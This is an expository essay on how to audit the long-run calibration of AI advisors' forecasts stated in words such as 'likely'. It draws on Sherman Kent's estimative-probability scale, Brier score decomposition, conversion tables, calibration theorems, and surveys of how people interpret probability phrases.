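# Auditing the long-run calibration of AI forecasts written in prose

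## Prose forecasts and what it means for them to be calibrated

A prose forecast is a statement about the future in ordinary language, with no numerical probability attached, such as "a recession looks unlikely this year" or "the bill will probably pass". Doctors, economists and intelligence analysts have long made such statements as part of their work. AI advisors, meaning deployed AI systems whose answers people use to make decisions, now make them too, often in passing while answering a question about something else. Auditing these forecasts means collecting a large number of them, waiting, and comparing the wording with what happened. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) says this is worth doing because experts and language models (the AI systems that generate text) are both good at plausible self-justification, and a forecast's success or failure gives some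 evidence about explanations that are otherwise hard to test.

Suppose a furniture importer asks an AI advisor in August whether to pay extra for early shipping. The answer includes the sentence "If the talks continue, a strike at the port looks unlikely this autumn." This is a sensible thing to tell an importer, but nobody can score it without first supplying an event, a deadline, a condition and a probability.

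The event might be an indefinite walkout by every dockworker, a one-day stoppage, or a refusal to work overtime. The deadline is vague because autumn ends on 30 November for meteorologists and about three weeks later for astronomers, and a strike that begins on 5 December falls between the two. The forecast also applies only if the talks don't collapse. If they collapse in September, the advisor has made no forecast about what follows, and the scorer should void the forecast, which means dropping it from the scoring. It is also unclear whether a two-week pause counts as a collapse. The probability is vague too, because "unlikely" could mean 10% or 35%.

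People who run forecasting tournaments settle most of this before anyone makes a forecast. They write resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether an event happened. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes a checklist that an AI agent uses to vet draft questions. Every key term needs a definition or a link to one, every date needs a year and a time zone, and a threshold has to distinguish "at least 50%" from "more than 50%". The agent also looks for technicalities that could make a question resolve contrary to its intent. The scorer of a prose forecast has to write similar rules after the fact, often knowing how things turned out, and can easily write them to favor the forecaster or to make the forecast look bad.

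Phrases such as "I am not very sure" do not correspond directly to numbers, as *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so researchers also need a rule for converting them into probabilities. Some use a conversion table that assigns a number or a range to each probability word ("likely", "almost certain" and so on). Others have a person or a second language model read the phrase in context and assign it a number. When readers do this for a whole forecast, setting aside their own opinion of the matter, the result is called an imputed probability.

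### Calibration, discrimination and confidence

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines it with a weather forecaster. He is calibrated if, over a very long run, it rains on 30% of the days when he puts the chance of rain at about 30%, and the same holds for every other probability he uses. An advisor that has called 200 events 70% likely is calibrated at that level if about 140 of them happened.

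This is a lower bar than it sounds. Dawid notes that a forecaster who always quotes the long-term frequency of rain would clear it. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, he says "30%" every morning, his calibration is perfect, and nobody learns from him when to carry an umbrella. He lacks discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from the events that do not. A rival who says 80% before most of the wet days and 10% before most of the dry ones has it. Discrimination can also exist without calibration: somebody who gives 60% to everything that later happens and 40% to everything that does not has sorted the events perfectly, with numbers that are far too timid. (*How to measure metacognition* uses the word "resolution" for a closely related quantity. Here resolution always means deciding whether an event happened.)

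A working system can have one of these properties without the other. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, published in September 2026, compares six image models that diagnose cattle from photographs. One model reached a balanced accuracy of about 82%, which is the share of images it got right for each diagnosis, averaged across the diagnoses. Its probabilities were nevertheless worse than quoting how common each diagnosis was among the images, so a vet could have made some use of its diagnoses but should have ignored the probabilities attached to them.

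Overconfident probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than the outcomes warrant. An advisor is overconfident if it gives 95% to fifty events and only 35 of them happen, or if it gives 5% to events that happen a quarter of the time. Underconfidence is the opposite error, as when events rated at 60% happen 85% of the time. Expecting too much to happen is a different error from either. A forecaster whose probabilities are all fifteen points too high is overconfident about the likely events, where 80% should have been 65%, and underconfident about the unlikely ones, where 30% should have been 15%.

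Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, complain that training for intelligence analysts focuses on overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence. They worry that analysts warned only about overconfidence will just shift their judgments towards the middle without thinking any harder. A developer who trains an AI advisor to hedge runs the same risk, and can only tell whether the advisor is now overconfident or underconfident by comparing its forecasts with outcomes.

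### Why a single forecast settles so little

Suppose the dockworkers do strike in October, while the talks are still going on. That wouldn't prove the advisor wrong. If "unlikely" meant 20%, one in five such events should happen, and this may have been one of them. An autumn without a strike wouldn't have proved the advisor right either, since it would be compatible with a probability of 5%, 20% or 45%.

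A record of many forecasts is more informative than a single forecast. Suppose ten forecasts each called an event unlikely, giving it a 20% chance, and six of the events happened. If the 20% figures were right and the events were independent, six or more would happen in fewer than one in a hundred such sets. Independence matters a good deal, because ten forecasts about the same wave of strikes may amount to little more than one test.

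A forecast or judgment with no hedge is an exception, because one contrary fact refutes it. Econlib (2015) reproduces a passage from *Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, about the 2002 American intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. The estimate stated without qualification what "Baghdad has". If it had given a probability of 60% or 70%, the absence of weapons would not have refuted it, though Tetlock and Gardner add that a figure that low might not have satisfied members of Congress who wanted proof beyond reasonable doubt.

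### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

Government analysts came across the problem early. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates issued NIE 29-51, an estimate of the chances of an invasion of Yugoslavia that year. The analysts concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped write the estimate and later directed the office from 1952 to 1967, told the story in a 1964 essay.

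Kent writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days after the estimate came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, who, like his colleagues, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20, with the rest spread in between. Later accounts give the same numbers but differ in how they describe the scene. In Kent's memoir, which *Beacon and Warning* (2018) quotes, the members write their odds down; Mandel and Tetlock give the same range as 1:4 to 4:1.

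The misunderstanding inside the Board bothered Kent more than the one with the State Department. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he wondered whether the Board's members had spent five months appearing to agree when they did not. No attack on Yugoslavia came in 1951, but that doesn't show whether the sentence was right, because one member who approved it had meant a 20% chance of attack and another had meant 80%.

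Kent tried to fix the problem with Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board. Their first rule was that "possible" must never take an adjective. They reserved it for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody can estimate. Kent's example is that it is possible a horse with three legs will win the race. For everything else they wanted a chart. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but dropped this version because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and readers would have missed them anyway. On their second attempt, they started from the numbers and used five grades between impossibility and certainty.

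| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent's scale of probability phrases is rough and, taken literally, has no phrase for a chance between 12% and 20%. Kent also saw a problem with "unlikely" and "improbable", which he listed as synonyms for "probably not". If something important has a 30% chance of happening, calling it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive to readers than the writer intended.

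Some of Kent's colleagues resisted the whole scheme. He called them the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians". By his account, the poets thought that writing about human affairs can convey only a general sense, and they wanted to keep expressions like "may well" and "distinctly possible" for their flavour. Kent replied that these expressions implied odds without stating them, and that the writers who used them could not have defended any particular odds. One poet accused him of trying to give language a bogus precision. *Beacon and Warning* reports that Kent said "I'd rather be a bookie than a goddamn poet" when another colleague objected that talk of 50-50 odds would make the CIA sound like a betting shop.

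He granted his opponents one good point, that there are probably as many poets among readers as among writers, so a careful choice of words may be lost on readers. The poets prevailed for the rest of the century, according to Heard's (2019) review of *War and Chance* in the CIA's journal, and official word lists multiplied only after 2005.

While Kent wanted readers to understand the odds in the estimates, Abbot Smith, who also worked on them, wanted to know how good those odds had been. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, Smith (1969) describes trying to count the right and wrong judgments and giving up. He reckoned that the office's papers since late 1950 contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them so easy that a high score would mean little. He could not check many of them at all. If the estimators wrote that a foreign leader was in serious trouble and nothing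 came of it, the trouble might still have been real. Other judgments concerned the response to an action that the United States never took.

Smith also considered how to judge a forecast that an event would "probably" happen if it did not. Smith took the word to mean a chance of about 60%, lower than the 75% on Kent's chart, and asked whether such a forecast was therefore 60% wrong. What if it turned out that the event had never had any real chance? What if the chance had been real, but the government had read the estimate and prevented the event?

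Much of this puzzle goes away when the scorer judges forecasts as a group instead of one at a time. Dawid says explicitly that calibration does not require a "true" probability of rain on a given day; the stated probabilities and the outcomes are enough. Calibration does not solve the harder problem of forecasts that cause their own failure. If people act on an AI advisor's warnings in time to prevent what it predicted, its record will look like that of an advisor that warns too often.

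Readers judge forecasts one at a time. In September 1962 the estimators considered whether the Soviet Union would put strategic missiles in Cuba. According to Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, the thrust of their paper was that this was unlikely. In October, aerial photographs showed the missiles. Kent wrote that "we came down on the wrong side", although he took "unlikely" to mean about one chance in four. Smith observes that the estimators never even wrote in the paper that the Soviets would "probably" refrain; the argument was laboured and inconclusive, and readers had to infer the conclusion from its general drift. Robert Kennedy nonetheless remembered the conclusion as being "without reservation". Smith decided that a complete statistical audit of the estimates was impossible, and would not judge them fairly even if it were possible. Anyone who attempts one has to answer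 his objections that some judgments are easy, some conditions are never met and some claims cannot be checked.

### Three questions for an audit

An auditor of an AI advisor can check whether its words match the probabilities it assigns, whether they match how often the events happen, and whether readers infer the intended odds from them. The answers can differ widely, as the Yugoslav estimate illustrates. Suppose that, over the years, 30% of the events that Kent's office called serious possibilities had happened. Kent's private 65% would then have been much too high, and the State Department would have ended up with roughly the right number by misreading him.

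A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to possible next words, and a researcher can use these to calculate how strongly the model favours one answer over another. The model can also write out a probability, as a number or a phrase. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) treats these as different kinds of probability, and *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes the written number as a separate channel. The two can differ, and it is unclear which should count as what the model believes. The 2022 paper notes that the calculated probability can be unavailable for systems that use outside resources, such as an advisor that searches for information, but anyone can read what the model writes.

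Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if its text enables users to make calibrated predictions of their own. This is arguably what users care about most. But the definition doesn't separate a reader's understanding of a forecast from the forecast's accuracy. A reader who misunderstands an inaccurate forecast can end up well calibrated, as the State Department does in the example above.

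From here on, the main subject is how well the advisor's words match events. An outsider can study this using only the advisor's answers and a record of what happened, and it bears directly on whether the advice deserves trust. It is not fully separate from the question about readers, because someone has to decide what number each phrase stands for. If 20% of the events an advisor called unlikely happened, a scorer who reads "unlikely" as 10% will find the advisor overconfident, and one who reads it as 30% will find the advisor underconfident.

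## How calibration is computed, and why it depends on the conversion table

The usual score for a set of forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability attached to forecast $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

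A low Brier score can come from skill or from easy questions. *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, separates the two by splitting the score into three parts. In the notation of Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, the split is

$$B = VI - DI + CI$$

To compute it, the scorer puts forecasts with the same probability into one group. There are $K$ groups. Group $k$ contains $N_k$ forecasts, all with probability $f_k$, and $\bar{o}_k$ is the fraction of its events that happened. The fraction that happened across all the groups, the base rate, is $\bar{o}$. Then

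$$VI=\bar{o}(1-\bar{o}),\qquad DI=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}N_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2,\qquad CI=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}N_k(f_k-\bar{o}_k)^2$$

$VI$ is the variance of the outcomes. It depends only on the events and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of them happen. $DI$ measures discrimination and grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the base rate. It has a minus sign because good discrimination lowers the score. $CI$ is the calibration error, the squared gap between each group's probability and its frequency, averaged over the forecasts.

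Suppose an AI advisor called ten events "likely" and ten "unlikely". Six of the likely events and three of the unlikely ones happened, so the base rate is 9 in 20, or 0.45. The scorer's conversion table assigns a probability of 0.75 to "likely" and 0.20 to "unlikely".

- Variance: 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475
- Discrimination: ½(0.60 − 0.45)² + ½(0.30 − 0.45)² = 0.0225
- Calibration error: ½(0.75 − 0.60)² + ½(0.20 − 0.30)² = 0.01625
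- Brier score: 0.2475 − 0.0225 + 0.01625 = 0.24125

The advisor looks overconfident, because events it called "likely" happened less than 75% of the time and events it called "unlikely" happened more than 20% of the time. The square root of the calibration error, about 0.13, is roughly the typical gap between forecast and observed frequency. Papers on language models more often report the "expected calibration error", which averages the absolute gaps instead of their squares and is 0.125 here.

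*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a more intuitive way to get the same parts, by comparing the Brier scores of three sets of forecasts. The advisor's forecasts score 0.24125. Replacing each probability with the frequency observed for its group (0.60 or 0.30) lowers the score to 0.225, and the difference of 0.01625 is the calibration error. Forecasting the base rate of 45% for all twenty events would score 0.2475. The recalibrated forecasts score 0.0225 lower than that, and this difference is the discrimination.

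### The same forecasts under other tables

Nothing in the advisor's text requires "likely" to mean 0.75. If the scorer had used 0.60 for "likely" and 0.30 for "unlikely", the calibration error would have been zero. Other tables would have led to other verdicts:

| "Likely" | "Unlikely" | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score | The advisor looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 0.265 | very overconfident |
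| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.0225 | 0.01625 | 0.24125 | overconfident |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.225 | perfectly calibrated |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.0225 | 0.00625 | 0.23125 | underconfident |

With the first table, the advisor does worse than someone who says 50% to everything. These readings of "likely" are all defensible. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) cites a 1983 experiment in which people read the word as anything from 0.3 to 0.8.

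Discrimination stays the same throughout because it depends only on how the advisor sorted the events. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes forecasting as sorting events into bins and then labeling each bin. Changing the labels changes the calibration error but not the sorting. In prose forecasts, the advisor sorts events by choosing words, and the scorer assigns each word a number as the label. The scorer can still reduce discrimination by giving two words the same number, which merges their bins.

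A scorer cannot tell from the words and outcomes alone whether the advisor is miscalibrated or the table is wrong. If 60% of the events an advisor called "likely" happened, the advisor may have meant 75% and been overconfident, or meant 60% and been well calibrated. Ten thousand forecasts would pin down the 60% precisely, but both explanations would still fit. The table has to come from outside the record, and the scorer has to settle on it before looking at the outcomes, because a scorer who picks it afterwards can get almost any verdict.

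Besides tables set by people and readings in context, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* lists learning the values from a small calibration set as a third way to turn a model's words into numbers. This is circular if the researcher measures calibration on the same outcomes used to fit the values, because the best-fitting table is the one that brings the error to zero. Fitting the table on the first half of a record and testing it on the second half is better, but this only shows whether the advisor uses its words consistently, so an advisor that always said "almost certain" for events with a 40% chance would pass.

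Tables made by people avoid the circularity but don't always cover the language an advisor uses. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) argues that a survey of 18 phrases, with a little over 120 respondents, is too narrow for natural conversation. It proposes a small model that converts whole sentences into numbers, and tests it against human readings of hedged sentences. Using a language model that hasn't been checked against human readings would be risky, because *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that models assign higher probabilities to probability words than people do.

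Once the table is fixed, a scorer can also recalibrate forecasts by recommending better wording. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, take the meanings of phrases from surveys, such as one of radiologists, and calculate which phrases a speaker should replace. The advice might be to change 30% of the "likely" verdicts to "maybe". Mandel and Barnes instead recalibrated the numbers, which leaves the wording readers see unchanged. By moving the points on the scale, they cut the calibration error of a set of Canadian intelligence forecasts from 0.016 to 0.0021.

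Wang and colleagues also give each phrase a spread of probabilities instead of a single number. If a fifth of readers put "likely" between 60% and 70%, a fifth of each "likely" forecast counts towards that range. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do something similar for whole statements, and record both readers' average interpretation and how much they agree. A spread reflects how people use language better than a single number does. It also matters to users, because a phrase that half of them read as 50% and half as 100% is a poor way to say 75%. But the calibration result still depends on the conversion table, since shifting the whole spread down by ten points would change it.

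A scorer who has no table worth trusting can avoid numbers altogether. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) scores models' words with Yule's Y, a measure of association that runs from −1 to 1. For the twenty forecasts it uses only the four counts, 6 and 4 for "likely" and 3 and 7 for "unlikely":

$$Y=\frac{\sqrt{6\times 7}-\sqrt{4\times 3}}{\sqrt{6\times 7}+\sqrt{4\times 3}}\approx 0.30$$

Yule's Y would turn negative if the "unlikely" events happened more often than the "likely" ones. The discrimination term in the Brier score decomposition would not show this reversal, because squaring removes the sign. But Yule's Y measures only discrimination, so a user cannot learn from it whether to read "likely" as 60% or 90%.

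### Errors in the assigned numbers

A conversion table can be right on average while the numbers assigned to individual forecasts are wrong, because context changes what a phrase means and readers make mistakes. These errors don't simply cancel out. For example, a perfectly calibrated advisor might make 100 forecasts at each of five levels (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) but express them in words, which a reader then converts to numbers. The reader puts a fifth of the forecasts at each level one step too high and a fifth one step too low, except that errors at 10% can only be too high and errors at 90% can only be too low.

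The reader's 90% group now contains 80 forecasts that stood for 90% and 20 that stood for 70%. Of the events in that group, 72 of the first 80 and 14 of the other 20 happen, for a total of 86 out of 100. In the 10% group, 14 happen. On a graph of frequency against assigned probability, the line is flatter at the ends than it should be, and the advisor looks overconfident even though the reader made all the mistakes.

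Starting from the true probabilities instead makes the same data seem to show underconfidence. The events with a true probability of 90% received 80 readings of 90% and 20 of 70%, for an average of 86%, which is less extreme than the truth. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and found that either result could appear, depending on the method of analysis. They reproduced the pattern with a model in which people form a true judgment and then report it with random error. Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, note that experiments on belief updating often start from the true probability, because the experimenter generates the events by a known random process. A scorer of real forecasts never knows the true probability and has to start from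 the assigned number, so random error shows up as overconfidence.

The size of the effect depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between forecasts. As a rough guide, the slope of the line is

$$\frac{\text{variance of intended probabilities}}{\text{variance of intended probabilities}+\text{variance of reading errors}}$$

Suppose the intended probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points around 50%, and the reading errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The slope is then 0.8, and events that the reader puts at 90% will happen only about 82% of the time.

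Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, fitted a model with errors of this kind to almost 40,000 answers to general-knowledge questions. The model reproduced the calibration curve to within about three percentage points, and they concluded that such data gave very little support for a real psychological bias towards overconfidence. That conclusion may not carry over to forecasts, but it does mean that a flattened curve is weak evidence against an advisor unless the scorer has some estimate of the reading error. Mistakes in judging outcomes also flatten the curve. In an example from Lehner and colleagues, judges who are right 90% of the time record a true frequency of 75% as 70%.

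The obvious remedy is to average several readers' estimates. In *The effects of averaging subjective probability estimates between and within judges*, Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) found substantial improvement with as few as two to six judges. They also predicted that an average may be well calibrated when the judges differ only by independent errors.

Averaging readers' estimates introduces its own bias near the ends of the scale. If an advisor's wording stands for 95%, a careless reader can be 35 points too low but at most five points too high. Five readers might say 97%, 96%, 95%, 92% and 60%, which average 88%. If the events happen 95% of the time, the advisor then looks underconfident. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains that this pull towards 50% affects the mean but not the median, which is 95% in this example. An auditor can check for the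 bias with little extra work by scoring both the mean and the median.

The other reason in the title is that forecasters who each hold part of the evidence stay cautious because they know they are missing the rest. This should matter less for readers who are only interpreting a text and setting aside their own opinions, so a scorer shouldn't apply a correction designed for panels of forecasters to panels of readers. Even for forecasters, the correction is not always right, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) considers when an average should be made less extreme instead.

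Averaging also improves the Brier score for a purely arithmetical reason unrelated to the advisor. If two readers put a forecast at 65% and 85%, their average of 75% scores 0.01 better than the average of their individual scores, whether or not the event happens. The gain always equals the variance of the readings. An audit with six readers will therefore tend to produce better Brier scores than one with a single reader, even for the same forecasts.

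None of this removes a consistent difference between readers. Two of Lehner and colleagues' readers gave average probabilities of 0.711 and 0.619 for the same documents. This gap of about nine percentage points comes from the choice of reader, and it is similar in size to the miscalibration an auditor might hope to find.

### How many forecasts are enough

Twenty forecasts are far too few to show much. Even if "likely" had stood for exactly 75%, "unlikely" for exactly 20%, and both had been perfectly calibrated, luck would produce an average calibration error of about 0.017 with ten forecasts of each kind, slightly more than the 0.01625 in the example. Luck also inflates discrimination. If all twenty events had the same 45% chance, discrimination would still average about 0.012, more than half of what the advisor achieved. According to *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability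 forecasts*, for reasons like these, the split gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve. The 0.225 in the example relies on hindsight, and new forecasts with the same corrections would probably do worse.

A more useful calculation starts with the error the scorer wants to detect. Say the table gives a phrase 80%, but only 70% of such events happen in the long run. By the usual conventions, a test should raise a false alarm 5% of the time and detect a real gap 80% of the time. For a two-sided test, which looks for errors in both directions, the number of forecasts needed is about

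$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2}+0.84\sqrt{0.7\times 0.3}}{0.8-0.7}\right)^2\approx 137$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and 80% standards. Detecting the five-point gap between 80% and 75% takes more than 500 forecasts. These numbers are for one phrase, so auditing an advisor that uses "likely", "probably" and "good chance" for different odds requires a separate sample for each.

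They also assume the outcomes are independent. When forecasts come in groups, the standard adjustment is to multiply the number of forecasts needed by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes within it. With ten forecasts on each subject and a correlation of 0.2, the number needed rises from 137 to about 384.

Forecasts on unrelated subjects can share errors too. Dawid discusses a 1977 argument by J. M. Harrison about someone who estimates quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. The person gives a value for each that is meant to be equally likely to be too high or too low, then learns that 80% of the true values were higher. If the estimates were independent, this would be almost impossible over many questions. Harrison argued that the quantities are related simply because the same person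 estimated them. The errors of a single AI model that answers every question can be related for the same reason.

Pooling different kinds of forecast gives scorers a bigger sample but can mislead them. Budescu and Johnson reanalysed a study in which 42 people shot basketballs from seven distances and stated their confidence before each shot. When all distances were pooled, higher confidence went with more successful shots. After the analysis accounted for distance and differences between people, confidence had no significant effect. An AI advisor could likewise score well on discrimination by knowing that bills usually pass in one country and usually fail in another, without being able to tell which bills are more likely to pass within either country.

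Splitting the record by topic can make a well-calibrated advisor look miscalibrated by chance. In an illustration by Juslin and colleagues, every group of answers has a confidence of 75% and a true accuracy of 75%. By luck, some groups score 70% and look overconfident, while others score 80% and look underconfident. An auditor who searches twenty topics for the advisor's worst one will therefore usually find one that looks miscalibrated, even if the advisor is well calibrated on all of them.

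### What the long run can show

Dawid's 1982 paper proves a theorem about how a forecaster must regard his own future record. The forecaster has to be coherent, which means that his probabilities fit together, so that nobody can offer him a set of bets he considers fair and is certain to lose on. Each day he forecasts the next day's weather, knowing everything that has happened so far. Someone then selects days for a test, using any rule that relies only on information available before the outcome. It could pick every day with a forecast near 30%, or every day after a wet one. Let $p_k$ be the fraction of the selected days up to day $k$ on which it rained, and $\pi_k$ the average probability he gave for them. If the selection never runs out of days, he must believe with probability 1 that

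$$p_k-\pi_k\rightarrow 0$$

A coherent forecaster is sure that he will turn out to be calibrated, but he may not be. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with the paper, gives the example of a person who is certain it will rain on every odd-numbered day and never on an even-numbered one. That person is coherent, but he will soon turn out to be wrong.

Dawid found the theorem troubling. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated and sensible ones know it, but a coherent forecaster has to rule out being miscalibrated. If he notices that it rains on only 20% of the days he gave a 30% chance of rain, and starts saying 20% instead, he is being incoherent. Dawid thought the forecaster should make the change anyway, and treat his own probabilities like a medical diagnosis program, which people use only while it seems to work. Kadane was less worried, partly because no finite run of bad forecasts can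 contradict a claim about an infinite run.

The theorem assumes that the forecaster learns every previous outcome. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that a coherent forecaster with this feedback always expects to be calibrated, while one without it expects to be calibrated only under a further condition. There is therefore even less reason to presume that an AI advisor will be calibrated if it never learns how its forecasts turned out.

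Auditors can use the theorem's selection rule, which is to choose the test set before the outcomes are known, without accepting anything about coherence. Choosing forecasts because of their outcomes makes the test unfair. For example, any advisor would look miscalibrated if tested only on forecasts that went viral after they failed.

The rule also exposes a forecaster who always states the base rate. Giving 45% to all twenty events in the earlier example makes both the calibration error and the discrimination zero. A forecaster can also become calibrated this way without knowing the base rate in advance. In one of Dawid's examples, a forecaster who has seen $r$ wet days out of $n$ gives a probability of $(r+1)/(n+2)$ for rain the next day. He starts at 50%, and if the frequency of rain settles down, he ends up calibrated while knowing nothing else about the weather. But if rain comes in spells,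 testing only the days after wet ones will show that he is miscalibrated, because it will rain more often on those days than he forecasts.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which may pick any sequence of wet and dry days. It proves that a forecaster who may randomise, for instance by tossing a coin to decide between announcing 30% and 60%, can bring his probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies on any sequence. A fixed rule fails because, as *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains, an opponent who knows the forecast can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so that every forecast is off by at least 50 points.

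A forecaster can do this without looking at the sky by keeping a tally of how often it rained after each number he might announce. If some number matches the frequency of rain on the days he used it, he uses it again. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring numbers such that it has rained too often after the lower and too seldom after the higher, and he chooses between them with a weighted coin. Rain tomorrow would make the lower number's record worse and the higher number's better, and a dry day would do the reverse. He weights the coin so that these effects roughly cancel on average. According to *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022), the error of such strategies shrinks with the square root of the number of forecasts, so halving it takes about four times as many.

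Good calibration alone doesn't show that an AI advisor knows anything, even if its developer never set out to exploit this. In an example from Foster and Hart, wet and dry days alternate. Forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day is as well calibrated as forecasting 100% on wet days and 0% on dry days, but the first has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second a score of 0. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested on the Brier score, not on calibration alone.

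They also show that miscalibration is fairly easy to repair by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the previous days that had the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the original calibration error, whatever the weather. The method uses only how the forecaster groups the days, so it works equally well when the forecasts are words. Someone with access to an advisor's record could read each new "likely" as the share of its earlier "likely" events that happened, without knowing what the word was supposed to mean. Most users have no such record and have to go by what "likely" means to them.

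## Experiments on what people mean by probability words

Most people can put a number on "likely", but they don't all pick the same one. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski ran an online quiz in which each person saw 19 probability phrases in random order and gave each a figure from 0 to 100% (Kucharski, *CAPphrase*). In 2026 he released the answers of more than 5,000 people, and Thimons (2026, *Tidy Tuesday*) calculated their spread. The table gives eleven of the phrases, with the range of answers left after dropping the lowest and highest tenths.

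| Phrase | Median | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 75% | 60–85% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| About even | 50% | 50–50% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Improbable | 10% | 1–30% |
| Highly unlikely | 5% | 1–20% |
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% |

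An auditor looking for a ten-point error in an advisor's use of "likely" therefore has to allow for a 25-point disagreement about what the word means. The quiz takers were self-selected, and most were well-educated native English speakers from Britain or America, so the general public may disagree even more. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than half the answers were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in a five, so a median of 75% may partly reflect a preference for round numbers. Nationality made little difference, with Americans giving figures about 1.03 times as high as British people did.

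Averages over many people are steadier. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) pooled 20 studies covering 52 expressions, with participants who were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. The average for most expressions varied only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought the results might support a standard code for turning expressions into numbers. They also found that, as a rule of thumb, adding "very" roughly halves the distance to the nearer end of the scale. If "likely" means 75%, "very likely" should mean about 87.5%, and if "unlikely" means 20%, "very unlikely" should mean about 10%. Kucharski's quiz used "highly" instead of "very", and its medians of 90% for "highly likely" and 5% for "highly unlikely" are not far from these values.

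*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 articles with samples of 11 to 683 people. The averages for 35 expressions rose fairly evenly from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". The 7% probably reflects the pull towards the middle that affects averages near the ends of the scale. For 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because a gap of a few points between two large samples can be statistically significant but small.

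Steady averages are weak evidence of what a particular writer meant. Vogel and colleagues cite an experiment in which people put "likely" anywhere from 50% to 95%, and other work suggesting that each person uses probability words consistently but can differ considerably from other people in what they mean by them. They also describe a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them quite different numbers. An auditor can therefore be more confident about which of two words is stronger than about the number either one stands for. Knowing the order helps somewhat in measuring discrimination but very little in measuring calibration.

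### "Possible", and how context changes a word

Mosteller and Youtz found modest variation in the meanings of probability words, except for "possible", which had distinctly different meanings for different people. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* gives the word's range as 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Its literal meaning is very weak, since events with a 5% chance and a 95% chance are both possible. Some readers probably take the word literally. Others may reason that a writer who thought the chance was 95% would have used a stronger word, and so settle on a number somewhere in the middle.

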